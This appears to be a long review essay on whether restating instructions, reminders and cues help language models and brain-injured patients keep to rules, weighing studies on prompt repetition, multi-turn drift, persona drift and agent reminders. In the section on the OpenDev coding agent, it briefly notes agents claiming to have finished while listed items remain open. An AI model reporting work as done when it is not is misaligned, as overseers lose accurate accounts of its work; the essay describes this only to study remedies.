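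With one rule, three arithmetic problems and no reminder, the three models complied 94, 80 and 100% of the time. In the first experiment, with the same amount of arithmetic but the rule buried in its original prompt, they complied 71, 84 and 84% of the time. The later prompts presented each rule as a labelled item, so a clear layout may account for much of the improvement that Mittal credits to the reminder. The comparison is rough, since the later experiment left out the closing-phrase and JSON rules, which had been among the most fragile.

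### The cost to arithmetic

Mittal also reports the reverse effect, that formatting rules make models worse at the added task. In the most prominent result, o4-mini's accuracy on arithmetic drops from 93% on single problems with no rule to 27% on sets of three problems with a rule. The paper gives no figure for sets of three without a rule, so it is unclear how much of the drop is due to the rule.

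In a comparison of single problems with single problems, arithmetic accuracy fell from 93.3 to 85.9% for o4-mini, from 87.8 to 84.4% for DeepSeek and from 94.4 to 83.3% for Llama. Multiple-choice accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points, and trivia answers hardly changed. So there does seem to be a loss of accuracy, but on arithmetic it is 3 to 11 points, not 66.

Even the 27% is suspicious, because o4-mini got 54% on sets of five problems, which should be harder than sets of three. The scoring program took the last number in the reply as the answer, and a formatting rule can easily put another number there. The 2,048-token limit on replies may have cut some answers short, but that should have hurt sets of five more. The multiple-choice scores may have a similar flaw. When the program found no standard answer phrase, it took the first capital letter from A to D, which would misread some answers written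 all in capitals.

### Restating a request across turns

In a conversation, a user can restate a request after the model has begun to answer it. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete requests into pieces and revealed at most one piece per turn. In one example, a boy called Jay is making snowballs. The user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready, then says, in separate turns, that he makes 20 an hour, that he needs 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the last piece arrives will give three hours, but the right answer is five.

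Across 15 models and six kinds of task, models performed 39% worse on average when they got a request in pieces over several messages than when they got it all at once. Laban and colleagues tried two forms of restatement with two of the models. In the recap condition, the user repeats all the pieces in one extra message at the end. In the snowball condition, each new message repeats all the earlier pieces and adds a new one. The table gives average scores out of 100 on four of the tasks.

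| How the request arrives | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Whole, in its original wording | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one list | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, with a recap | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| One piece per turn, as a snowball | 61.8 | 65.3 |

The recap recovered 44% of the loss for GPT-4o-mini and 52% for GPT-4o, while the snowball recovered 31% and 18% respectively. The paper reports a benefit of 15 to 20% for the snowball, which matches only the GPT-4o result. The recap also gave the models one more attempt at the answer, which may account for part of its advantage. The recap is hard to use in practice because nobody knows which message will be the last.

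The recap message contains everything in the single list, yet the models scored 14 to 18 points lower with it than with the list alone. Unlike the list, the recap follows a conversation that includes the model's own early answers. Laban and colleagues found that models commit to a full answer too soon and then rely on it, even when it is wrong. Restating the user's words does not remove that answer from the context.

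Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested how a model's earlier replies affect its later ones, using five models including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They replayed finished conversations, replacing each of the model's earlier replies with the single word "Acknowledged", and had the model write the last reply again. Scores rose by an average of 2.7 points out of 100 over nearly 3,000 conversations. In a smaller set, the gain was 6.9 points with the short replacement and 6.8 with one as long as the original reply, so a shorter context does not explain the gain.

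The average gain is small, perhaps because deleting a reply also deletes any useful work in it. Li and colleagues then took 237 conversations that had clearly gone worse than the single-message version and replaced one reply at a time. At least one replacement improved the result in 64% of them. So for some conversations, removing a bad reply is a better remedy than repeating the request.

This differs considerably from neglect as defined at the start, because the model gives its first answer before it receives the requirement it will fail to meet. It becomes neglect only if the model later receives the fact that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes, could use it, and still keeps its answer of three hours.

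### Reminders of a goal and of standing rules

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) had models play customers talking to a shop's or airline's assistant. Each model had a fixed goal from the start, such as exchanging a keyboard. In the reminder condition, it received that goal again at turns 4 and 7.

At each turn, they compared the model's probabilities for the next pieces of text with those of GPT-4.1, which served as the standard. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. Another model, o1, rated each reply from 1 to 5 for how well it fitted the customer's goal and character.

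| Model | Divergence, without and with reminders | Rating, without and with reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.83, 5.39 | 2.84, 3.30 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 6.82, 6.38 | 2.86, 3.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.88, 6.07 | 2.69, 3.42 |

Reminders cut the divergence by 6 to 12% and raised the rating by about half a point or more. Another table in the paper gives very different numbers for what seems to be the same comparison, with divergences from 0.21 to 0.53 and ratings from 4.1 to 5.0, and it lists a different Qwen model. Results were better with reminders in both tables, but the tables can't describe the same runs, and the paper doesn't reconcile them.

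Dongre and colleagues also argue that drift levels off instead of growing, and that reminders lower the level at which it settles. They estimated this level by fitting a line, ΔD = a + bD, where D is the divergence at one turn and ΔD is the change by the next. Drift settles where the change is zero, at D = −a/b. With reminders, the estimate fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for Llama 3.1 70B, although they describe the downward shift as consistent.

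They interpret the negative slope b as a force that pulls the model back towards its goal. But a slope near −1 would also appear if each turn's divergence were random scatter around a fixed average, because a lower value tends to follow an unusually high one. Four of the six fitted slopes lie between −0.96 and −1.25. The data suggest that divergence stayed within limits over these fairly short conversations, but they are weak evidence that a force kept it there.

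None of these conversations included an equally long message that did not mention the goal, and even an uninformative message may help. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied how a model's manner changes over long coding sessions. After hours of debugging, a model that would normally say it has no preferences may say that its favourite programming language is Python. They restored the usual manner in nearly all the models they measured by inserting one short exchange that reminded the model of its role and showed the kind of answer they wanted. Their placebo exchanges suggest that much of the effect was a general reset. The irrelevant sentence in Hood and Hutchison's experiment raised the same doubt about reminders for people.

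Putting a standing rule back into the context can also seem more effective than it is. In *Rhea*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a user who tells a model to begin every reply with the letter "o". The model does so once and then stops. Their system recognises such rules and keeps them at the start of the context, while it compresses or discards old conversation that has little to do with the current question. A later paper on the method, *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026), reports an adherence score of 8.18 with the store of rules and 1.95 with the filtering but no store. However, a filter that selects by topic may well discard the rule about the letter "o" when the user asks about sport, in which case the store is correcting a problem that the filter created.

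### Repeating the whole prompt

The easiest way to restate instructions is to paste the entire prompt in twice. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tried this with seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using standard tests of knowledge and mathematics and two tasks of their own. They told the models to answer without working through the problem first. Repeating the prompt reliably raised accuracy in 47 of 70 comparisons and reliably lowered it in none. By their fairly lenient criterion for reliability, chance alone would produce three or four gains and about as many losses.

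In one task designed by Leviathan and colleagues, a model is given a list of 50 names and asked for the 25th. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite answered correctly 21% of the time with one copy of the prompt and 97% with two. To check whether a longer input alone was enough, they replaced the second copy with full stops of the same length, which did not help.

Repetition helps because of how these models process text. Most language models are transformers, which build an internal representation of each piece of text by drawing on other pieces. In the usual kind, a piece can draw only on those to its left. The model therefore processes all 50 names before it reaches the question, so its representations of the names can't reflect what the user wants to know. When the list appears again after the question, the model can use the question in representing the names. Leviathan and colleagues found, as this account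 predicts, that repetition helped more when the answer options came before the question than when they came after.

The same account predicts little benefit from restating a rule that is already in the system prompt, because the rule comes before everything else and the model can use it on the first reading. It would predict more benefit for a rule that comes after a long document, since the model has read the whole document without it.

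These experiments also measure whether answers are correct, not whether the model follows a rule. They show that repetition can help a model use information in its context, but miscounting a list of names is a different failure from neglecting an instruction.

Repeating only part of the prompt has given mixed results. *Asking Again and Again* (Shaier, 2024) tested five models on reading comprehension, stating each question one, three or five times in the prompt, and found no significant gain from repetition. *PARTREP* (Widjaja, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had more success by repeating only the part of the prompt, about 15%, that was hardest for the model to predict. With the small model Qwen 2.5-3B, average accuracy on seven tests was 66.9% with no repetition, 68.5% with full repetition and 68.3% with the selected pieces. Full repetition doubles the memory the prompt takes up, which is a serious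 drawback when the prompt is long.

### An instruction's share of attention

In a transformer, a mechanism called attention sets how much the model draws on each earlier piece of text. It gives each piece a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. A piece with score *s* gets a weight proportional to *e*ˢ, where *e* is about 2.718.

Suppose the context holds an instruction of 10 pieces and 990 pieces of other text. Each instruction piece scores 2 and every other piece scores 0. Since *e*² is about 7.39 and *e*⁰ is 1, the instruction's share of attention is

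10 × 7.39 / (10 × 7.39 + 990 × 1) = 73.9 / 1,063.9 = 6.9%.

A second copy of the instruction raises its share to 147.8 / 1,137.8, or 13.0%. In general, if one copy has a share *p*, then *k* equally weighted copies have a share of *kp* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*p*). A second copy therefore nearly doubles a small share but increases a large one by a smaller proportion.

If the conversation then grows until it contains 9,990 pieces of other text, one copy of the instruction has a share of 0.7%, and two copies have 1.5%. The rule is still there word for word, but its share has fallen almost tenfold, and one reminder recovers only a small part of the loss.

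The example also shows that prompt repetition cannot work by raising the instruction's share. Repeating the whole context doubles the instruction but also doubles the other text, to 1,980 pieces, so the share stays at 6.9%. Any benefit must come from the earlier text available to the second copy or from that copy's position.

An experimenter can also raise the scores directly, without adding any text. Adding 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to each instruction score increases the instruction's share of attention as much as a second copy would. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) reports boosts of this kind in two small Qwen models that had a system prompt to answer only in French. In long outputs from the smaller model, the share of samples entirely in French rose from 31% to 94%. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the boost changed only attention. In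 eight-turn conversations with the larger model, the improvement was too small to be statistically reliable. The boost also had a side effect when the experimenters forced the larger model to write at length: it discussed the instruction itself in the second half of 56% to 69% of outputs, up from 19%.

The arithmetic leaves out most of what a real model does. A transformer has many layers, each with many sets of attention scores, and some of these may strongly favor instructions. If the instruction pieces in the example scored 8 instead of 2, their share would be 97%, and a second copy would add almost nothing. Two copies also rarely score the same, because they are in different positions and follow different text. Even when attention passes the instruction on, later layers may make little use of it, or training may have taught the model to defer to the latest request.

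The position of an instruction also affects compliance. Shin tested models on four arrangements of the same rules about how to carry out a task. Compliance ranged from 26% when a rule appeared in a tool's description to 65% when the prompt repeated it, but a rule's content explained four times as much of the variation as its position. Later placement can reduce compliance. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) tested nine models with instructions to use something an exact number of times, and moving the target towards the end of the instruction lowered compliance by 18 points.

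### Newer models and reasoning

The benefit of repeating a prompt mostly disappears when a model can reason before it answers. When Leviathan and colleagues asked their models to think step by step, repetition improved results in five comparisons, worsened them in one and made no reliable difference in 22. They point out that reasoning often begins by repeating parts of the request, so the model makes a second copy itself. *Replay Before You Reply* (2026) shows the same pattern within one model, Qwen2.5-32B. Repeating the question raised its average score by 3.1 points when the prompt required a direct answer, but by only 0.7 with an ordinary prompt.

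When models must answer immediately, the benefit of restating the problem doesn't shrink in newer models. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) gave models arithmetic problems and let them write only the answer. The table shows the percentage they got right when the problem was stated once, stated ten times, and stated once followed by the numbers from 1 to 100.

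| Model | Stated once | Ten copies | Once, then counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.0 | 14.3 | 14.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.7 | 13.5 | 14.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 26.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8 | 59.8 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2 | 68.3 | 31.8 |

The models that did best initially gained most from the extra copies, while GPT-5.1 got slightly worse. Counting to 100 helped Claude Opus 4.5 almost as much as nine more copies of the problem. This suggests that the gain came mostly from using the extra text as room for computation, rather than from reading the problem again. The full stops in the earlier experiment had no such effect, perhaps because those models were weaker. Gemini 3 Pro doesn't fit this explanation, since counting lowered its score by 21 points.

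Whether the effect shrinks therefore depends on how people use the model. Reasoning is now common, and it removes most of the gain in answering questions. There is much less evidence for standing rules. The one reasoning model Mittal tested, o4-mini, still broke rules under load. Its gain from the reminder sentence was the largest of the three, but could easily be due to chance.

Recent models still have trouble with conversations over several turns. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups, though the judge could not see some of the earlier evidence and may have marked the later answers too harshly. *Found in Conversation* (2026) addresses the problem with training instead of restatement. Its baseline models lost at least 31% on mathematics problems given in pieces, and training recovered 75 to 100% of the loss. If developers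 train this weakness away, users will have less reason to repeat themselves.

Repetition can also do harm. In the experiment by Widjaja and colleagues, full repetition raised Qwen 2.5-3B's average score but lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 62.5% to 60.3%. Copying from the prompt during reasoning may also be a bad sign. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) found that when DeepSeek-V3.2 worked on very long mathematics problems, it copied far more text from the prompt when its answer was wrong than when it was right. The pattern held among problems with the same number of steps, although a model may also copy more because it is already failing to solve the problem.

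The clearest harm comes from repeating something the model should avoid. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied small models working as agents that had just made a faulty request to a tool and seen the error message. When the failed request stayed in the context verbatim, the models tended to make it again, and more so after each further failure. Instructing them not to repeat failed requests made no measurable difference. When the scaffold replaced the failed request with a description of what had gone wrong, the models stopped making exact repeats. A reminder that quotes a model's mistake to correct it may also make the model more likely to repeat it.

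## Cues that prompt a review or trigger an action

A reminder does not have to quote the rule or even use words. Someone who finds a knot in a handkerchief learns only that there was something to remember, which can be enough, depending on what was missing.

### What a cue can do

Suppose the clerk's mail program freezes for two seconds at random times during the day. The freeze has nothing to do with finance, but it may interrupt her absorption in the discount long enough for her to think about the rest of the job. If the program instead shows the words "Copy finance on quotes" at random times, it also reminds her what she meant to do. A chime that sounds whenever she presses "send" marks the moment to act without naming the action. A message reading "Copy finance?" that appears as she presses "send" interrupts her, reminds her of the goal and marks the moment to act. This makes it a good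 choice for an office, but an experiment that tested only this message could not separate the three effects.

A content-free cue such as a chime works only after someone has told the clerk to stop and review her goals whenever she hears it. Unlike a question about the rule, the chime doesn't reveal it, so if she then adds the copy, she must have remembered the rule, which is evidence that the goal was still stored.

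The chime is an imperfect test of whether the clerk remembers the rule. If it fails, she may have forgotten the rule or ignored the chime. If it works, the rule was in her memory, but she might not have been able to state it a minute earlier, because people sometimes can't retrieve what they have stored. The chime must also give no information about the task. If it sounded only for emails containing a price, it would soon become a signal to copy finance.

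A language model's context contains the rule word for word, so storage is hardly in doubt. A content-free cue therefore tests whether the model can use the rule without having it repeated.

### Tones in the Hotel test

Manly, Hawkins and colleagues (2002), in *Rehabilitation of Executive Function*, tested content-free cues on ten patients with brain injuries. The patients took the Hotel test, which allows 15 minutes for five tasks. Finishing all five would take more than an hour, so the instruction is to do some of each, which leaves about three minutes per task. The main difficulty is keeping track of the time and leaving a task unfinished to start another.

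Each patient took the test with and without brief tones meant to interrupt them and make them think about the overall goal. Without the tones, the patients did significantly worse than healthy volunteers of similar age and IQ. A common error was to carry on with one job and leave too little time for the others, or never start them. With the tones, the patients improved significantly and no longer differed significantly from the volunteers on important measures.

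Manly and colleagues concluded that the test can help distinguish goal neglect from poor memory or poor comprehension. A patient who had never understood that there were five jobs to try could not have learned this from a tone.

That seems right, but the result has two weaknesses. With only ten patients, a remaining difference from the volunteers could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The tones may also have done more than prompt a review. Patients can correct the most common error by leaving the current job, and in this test almost any moment is a reasonable time to leave. A patient who switched jobs at each tone would score better without thinking about the overall goal. That patient would still need to remember that other jobs existed, so the inference about storage holds, but it is less clear that the tones worked by making people review their goals.

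### STOP messages and telephone calls

A later experiment from the same group closed this gap by using a task with fixed times. Fish, Evans and colleagues (2007), in *Rehabilitation of executive dysfunction following brain injury*, asked 20 people with brain injuries and poor prospective memory to ring a voicemail service at four set times a day for ten days. The participants first learned to associate the word "STOP" with pausing and reviewing their goals. They also learned the call times by a method that prevents wrong guesses, so that few failures would come from not knowing when to ring.

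On five of the ten days, chosen at random, they received text messages with the cue word at random times. They made more calls on those days, and made them closer to the right time.

The texts came at random times, so nobody could use them as an alarm for their calls. But a text at 10:20 can lead a person to run through the day's calls, realise that the next is at 11:00 and begin to watch the clock. If the texts worked this way, a review can help even when it comes well before the moment to act.

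The comparison is also better controlled than most. The same people had the same training on both kinds of day, so neither can explain the difference, and the random choice of days makes it unlikely that the cued days just happened to be easier. But the comparison doesn't show whether the word "STOP" mattered, because participants got no message at all on the other days. A text from the researchers would also remind participants of the researchers, who wanted them to make phone calls, so the cue may not have been quite as free of content as its name suggests.

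### A trial with everyday intentions

Gracey, Fish and colleagues, in *A randomized controlled trial of Assisted Intention Monitoring (AIM) for the rehabilitation*, dealt with that objection by sending messages to the control group too. They also measured whether people did what they meant to do each day, which matters more than whether they called a voicemail service.

The researchers randomised 74 people who had acquired a brain injury more than a year earlier and had trouble organising daily life. Each person listed their own intentions, some daily and some one-off. The researchers added a few more, such as keeping the phone charged, along with four daily phone calls, three of them at set times. The main outcome was the share of intentions each person achieved per day, averaged over the last two weeks of each three-week phase. An answerphone recorded the calls, but people judged their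 own success on the other intentions and noted it in a diary.

In the first phase, half the participants had two training sessions of up to two hours each and then received eight "STOP" texts every working day. The texts came at random times but never within half an hour of a scheduled call. The control group had sessions of the same length, in which they learned about brain injury and played Tetris. Their eight daily texts read "AIM research study. Please ignore". In the second phase, the control group received the training and the STOP texts. The other group now received no texts, because any message from the study might by then have prompted a review.

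In a planned per-protocol analysis, Gracey and colleagues compared the two phases among people who completed the trial. Participants achieved 3.7 percentage points more of their intentions with the training and STOP texts than without (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 7.4), or roughly one more every three days for someone with ten intentions a day. The gain was 7 points on the phone calls and 3 points on everything else.

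About a fifth of the participants dropped out. In an intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps everyone in their randomly assigned group even if they drop out, the two groups differed by 1 point after the first phase, with an interval from −9 to 11.

Most of the gap between 3.7 points and 1 comes from comparing phases rather than from excluding the people who dropped out. When the researchers compared the groups after the first phase using only those who finished, they found a difference of 1.4 points, which was not significant either. The comparison between phases is more precise, because each person serves partly as their own control. It is also harder to interpret, because one group's control phase consisted of dull texts before any training and the other's of no texts after it. The interval around the intention-to-treat result easily includes 3.7 points, and the trial is compatible with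 either a small benefit or none.

The placebo texts were a good control in that they interrupted people and reminded them of the study, as the STOP texts did. But they also told people to take no notice, and someone who gets eight such texts a day probably stops reading them, so the interruption may have been weaker. The control group also lacked the training, so the first phase can't separate the effect of the training from that of the texts. Gracey and colleagues point out that any benefit was detectable only while people were getting the cues, though by the second phase more time had also passed since the first group's training.

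People's scores on tests of planning and verbal fluency, which they took without cues, did not improve. So if the texts helped, they did so as an external support and did not fix the underlying difficulty. A brain-imaging study described in the same paper fits this view. Periodic alerts did not improve performance on a monotonous attention test, but activity in the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex fell while the alerts were on. The experimenters took this to mean that the alerts reduced the effort people needed to stay on task.

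### Goal Management Training

The sessions in the trial were a short form of Goal Management Training, a course for people who have trouble organising their behaviour. The full course usually takes eight or more group sessions. Participants learn how slips of attention happen, with examples such as walking into a room and forgetting why. They practise stopping to check what they are doing against a "mental blackboard" on which they picture their goals, and splitting a large goal, such as a trip, into manageable steps. STOP stands for "Stop, Think, Organise, Plan".

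*Effectiveness of Goal Management Training® in Improving Executive Functions* (Stamenova and Levine, 2019) combined 21 studies of the course and measured effects with *g*, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores.

| Outcome | *g* |
|---|---|
| Working memory | 0.44 |
| Practical tasks of daily life | 0.39 |
| Mental health | 0.31 |
| Long-term memory | 0.27 |
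| Executive functioning | 0.23 |

A *g* of 0.39 means the average trained person did better than about 65% of untrained people, where 50% would be no effect. The gains persisted at follow-up, and longer courses had better results. The studies were small, and their results varied a good deal.

The meta-analysis supports the course but doesn't show which part of it produced the gains. Trained participants learned to stop, to review and to split their goals, and they also spent hours with a therapist and usually with other patients. Any of these could have produced the gains, including the gain in mental health, which may be unrelated to neglect. Longer courses had better results, but they contain more of every part, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. To measure the effect of stopping, researchers would have to run the course without it, or hold the course constant and vary the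 cue, as Fish and colleagues did from day to day. A 2016 trial combined the full course with text reminders and found improvements that lasted six months, but no group took the course without the texts, so the trial didn't show what the texts had added.

### If-then plans

Unlike a STOP message, which someone has to send, an if-then plan uses a situation that will come up anyway. Gollwitzer and Oettingen describe the mechanism as handing control of the action to the cue. Someone with only a goal ("I want to keep finance informed") has to notice an opportunity and decide to act on it. The clerk plans to copy finance whenever she types a currency sign. The sign is then supposed to trigger the action, because planning makes the sign easier to notice and the next step easier to begin.

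This makes a plan useful to someone too busy to review anything, but it also makes the plan narrow. The clerk's plan won't help her if she writes "twelve hundred pounds" in words.

The largest body of evidence is a meta-analysis of 642 tests, *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025; first published online in 2024). Average effects ranged from *d* = 0.27 to 0.66 depending on the kind of outcome (*d* is closely related to *g*). Effects were larger when plans had an explicit if-then form, when people rehearsed them, and when people were highly motivated to reach the goal.

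The proposed mechanism predicts the advantage of the if-then form, but the evidence for that advantage comes from comparing different studies, and those that used strict if-then wording may have differed in other ways. Anyone who rehearses a plan also repeats the goal, so part of the benefit of rehearsal may come from restatement. The role of motivation fits the definition of neglect fairly well, because a plan can help people who have accepted a requirement but doesn't make them accept it.

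The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation Intentions*, a reference page, gives the averages behind that range. The average *d* was 0.36 across all outcomes and 0.27, the bottom of the range, for changes in behaviour. A *d* of 0.27 means the average planner did better than about 61% of people without a plan. An earlier meta-analysis of 94 tests, from 2006, had put the overall average at 0.65.

Some of what remains may be due to publication bias, the tendency for studies with positive results to be published more often than others. The estimate depends heavily on how researchers correct for this bias. Trim-and-fill, which adds studies that seem to be missing when the results are lopsided, lowered the average only from 0.36 to 0.35. Robust Bayesian meta-analysis averages over many statistical models, including some that assume no effect, and it gave 0.15 (95% interval 0.08 to 0.22).

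The lower figure isn't necessarily more accurate. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* argues that the Bayesian method can shrink real effects twice, first by expecting effects to be small and again by giving some weight to models with no effect. Even so, the interval here excludes zero, so if-then plans probably help, by an amount between very small and modest. *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children*, which pools 42 studies with nearly 13,000 participants, likewise finds a small-to-medium effect.

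Single studies vary much more than these averages suggest. In one study described by The Behavioral Scientist, 114 women at an English medical practice returned a questionnaire about cervical screening, and some had to write down when, where and how they would make the appointment. Within three months, 92% of those who wrote a plan had attended, compared with 69% of the others. But in a field experiment with 287,228 registered Democrats in Pennsylvania, phone calls that led voters through a plan for election day raised turnout only from 42.9% to 43.8%. Many of those voters never picked up, and the estimated increase among people the callers reached was 4.1 percentage points. The comparison group received no call, so a plain reminder to vote might have done as much.

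Few of these outcomes measure neglect alone. A woman may miss a screening because she is frightened, can't get away from work, or has forgotten that she meant to go. The meta-analysis is good evidence that planning helps people do what they intend, but weaker evidence that it helps people who could have stated the requirement at the moment they ignored it.

### Pointing a model back to its instructions

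A two-sentence message telling a model to remember its instructions, without restating them, is similar to a text that reads "STOP". *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared such a message with full re-injection in a controlled experiment.

Researchers had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play students with ADHD symptoms chatting to a friend about school. The system prompt described symptoms such as losing focus, misplacing things and interrupting people. Earlier work by the same group found that models' spontaneous behaviour drifted from such a persona, although they still gave answers that fitted it when asked directly, much as a person can know a rule without acting on it.

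Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 messages, half of them from the student. After every four messages, four models rated the latest stretch on an ADHD questionnaire that clinicians use, with a maximum of 54 points. They saw neither the persona nor the rest of the conversation. Except in the control conversations, the software sometimes inserted a message before the student's next reply and deleted it straight afterwards:

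- The reflective reminder told the model to remember the persona in its system prompt and to continue in a way that reflected it.
- Full re-injection repeated the whole persona.
- Behaviour-specific instruction came from another model, which looked at the latest stretch of conversation, saw which symptoms had faded and wrote a few sentences on how to show them.

The reminder and the full persona appeared either on a fixed schedule (after the second, fourth and sixth ratings) or whenever the rating had moved by about 4.3 points or more from its first value. The specific instruction appeared only when the rating had moved that far.

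| Message | Timing | First rating | Last rating | Later decline per rating | Reduction in decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | 2.39 | – |
| Reflective reminder | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 1.86 | 22% |
| Reflective reminder | Triggered | 26.6 | 10.6 | 1.74 | 27% |
| Full persona | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 1.56 | 35% |
| Full persona | Triggered | 26.2 | 12.9 | 1.47 | 38% |
| Specific instruction | Triggered | 26.6 | 18.9 | 0.32 | 87% |

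The reflective reminder had roughly two thirds of the effect of repeating the whole persona, so a model can get much of the benefit of re-injection from a pointer to text it already has. The full persona's remaining advantage was small but statistically reliable overall, and Leins and colleagues call it tentative. With the milder of two versions of the persona, the reminder was not reliably better than no message, whereas the full text was. They suggest that a general pointer may be enough to restore a strongly marked character but not a subtle one, though they did not test this directly.

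The percentages make all the messages look somewhat more effective than they were. They count only the decline after the second rating, because no message could have had an effect before then, but the control conversations had already lost about eight of their 20 points by that time. Over the whole conversation, the specific instruction cut the loss by about 60%, not 87%.

The effect of a message was also brief. On the fixed schedule, stretches with a message alternated with stretches without one. Ratings fell by an average of 4.8 points in stretches without the reflective reminder and by 0.6 with it. With the full persona, they fell by 5.2 points without it and rose by 0.8 with it. The steep early fall exaggerates the contrast, but nearly all the decline happened while no message was present. The last rating came just after the third message, when these remedies were at their best. By contrast,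 students who repeated the goal of the Stroop task kept the benefit for 24 trials. However, the software deleted each message after one reply, and the effect of a reminder left in the context might have lasted longer.

It is hard to say how much of this was neglect. A real student with ADHD who has described a lost worksheet would presumably move on to other things, and judges who saw only four messages at a time would score that as fewer symptoms, even if the student was perfectly in character. It is also hard to say how much the reminder's wording mattered, because no condition included an irrelevant message. Some of the reminder's effect could come from any interruption, as the placebo exchanges in Ding and colleagues' coding sessions suggest.

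The specific instruction scored clearly higher than the other messages. Like the error feedback that finally worked for everyone in the letter-monitoring task, it tells the model what it has left out. But the model that wrote the instructions had access to the ratings on the same 18 questions that decided the score, so the instructions may have helped the student do well on the questionnaire rather than play the part better. That model could also use the recent conversation, which the other messages did not take into account.

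### Whether to wait for signs of drift

Triggered messages did not reliably work better than scheduled ones, although they should have if a cue works by arriving when it is needed. With the content held constant, triggering slowed the decline by a further 0.11 points per rating, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.29. Triggering also produced more messages. The typical conversation had five triggered reminders or four triggered copies of the persona, compared with three of either on the fixed schedule.

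Leins and colleagues point out that this kind of trigger is always late, because it can only detect drift that has already happened. Another, simpler reason may be that a persona applies to every reply, so a cue is no more necessary at one point in the conversation than at another. Timing should matter more for requirements that apply at one particular point, like the closing phrases that Mittal's models often left out.

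*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source coding agent. Its system prompt may tell the model to run the tests after every code change. The model does so at first but stops after about 20 tool calls, as file contents and error messages pile up. Bui reports seeing this consistently in sessions with more than 15 tool calls, and decided against repeating the whole system prompt every few turns because most of it would be irrelevant at any given time.

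OpenDev instead watches for eight situations in which the agent tends to go wrong. Some of them are:

- a tool has failed and the model has not tried again
- the model has read five or more files in a row without doing anything else
- the model says it has finished while items on its list are still open
- the user has approved a plan and the model has not started on it

When one of these situations occurs, the software adds a short message to the end of the context, just before the model's next step. The message concerns only that situation. For example, if a file has changed since the model read it, the message says so and tells the model to read the file again and retry.

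These reminders signal when the model should act, and most also restate what it should do. They resemble if-then plans, except that a person with such a plan has to notice the situation, whereas here a program detects it and the model only has to respond. If the reminders work, they show that the model can act on a requirement when something else detects the occasion, but not that the model could have learned to detect it.

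Bui also describes some lessons from earlier versions:

- Reminders worked better as user messages than as system messages, perhaps because a model treats a user message as something that needs a response.
- A general "try again" after an error did less than advice that fitted the type of error.
- Without a limit, some reminders appeared at every step, and the agent got stuck responding to the reminder instead of working. OpenDev now repeats a reminder about unfinished items at most twice and one about an error at most three times.

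All of this evidence comes from engineers' experience. Bui describes higher compliance and better recovery but gives no rates for either, and no comparison in which only the reminders changed. A developer who adds a reminder after a bad session and then sees a good one can't know how the second session would have gone without it. The advice is plausible, and a developer could hardly misread the looping in particular. But the evidence doesn't show whether a reminder works because of its timing, its content or its place at the end of the context.

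### Guidance inserted at the error

Kim, Nam and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled comparison of guidance given at the moment of need and guidance given in advance. They adapted a standard set of customer-service conversations with an airline and an online shop. In each, the customer first made a request that was ambiguous or that the service could not fulfil, the agent replied, and the customer wrote back. One customer asks for an upgrade to a reservation, the agent assumes this means business class, and the customer answers, "That's not what I meant."

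To recover from an ambiguous request, the agent had to file an internal report on the misunderstanding and then do what the customer wanted. If the request was impossible, it had to hand the customer over to a human.

In a method called Reasoning Inception (ReIn), a separate model reads the conversation before the agent replies. If it recognises a known problem, it writes a paragraph with a diagnosis and a recovery plan, and the software adds this paragraph to the agent's context as if it were the agent's own thought. The agent's system prompt stays the same.

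For comparison, Kim and colleagues put recovery instructions into the system prompt instead of using ReIn. Claude Sonnet 3.7 filled every role. In the shop conversations, agents with the longer system prompt recovered more often than agents without any guidance, and agents with ReIn did better still. In a third setup, agents with the longer prompt also criticised and revised their reply once, at the point where ReIn would have intervened. This setup also did worse than ReIn, so extra work on the reply does not explain ReIn's whole advantage.

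The two kinds of guidance differed in more than their position, so this result does not prove that late guidance works better than early guidance. An agent with instructions in its system prompt has to detect for itself that the customer's request is ambiguous. With ReIn, another model detects the ambiguity and passes its diagnosis to the agent. Much of the benefit may come from this diagnosis, since the agents gained less when it came from a small Llama model with 3 billion parameters, mainly because that model often missed the problem. Testing timing alone would require inserting the same sentence either just before the decision or well before it.

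The main test also made the diagnosis easier than it would be in practice, because every conversation contained a problem and the experimenters applied ReIn at the turn where it appeared. Applying ReIn at every turn, which they tried only with the airline, still improved results in most types of conversation. (Sonnet 3.7 and the other agent model, Claude Haiku 3.5, are both old by now, and newer agents may need less help in noticing that a customer is annoyed.)

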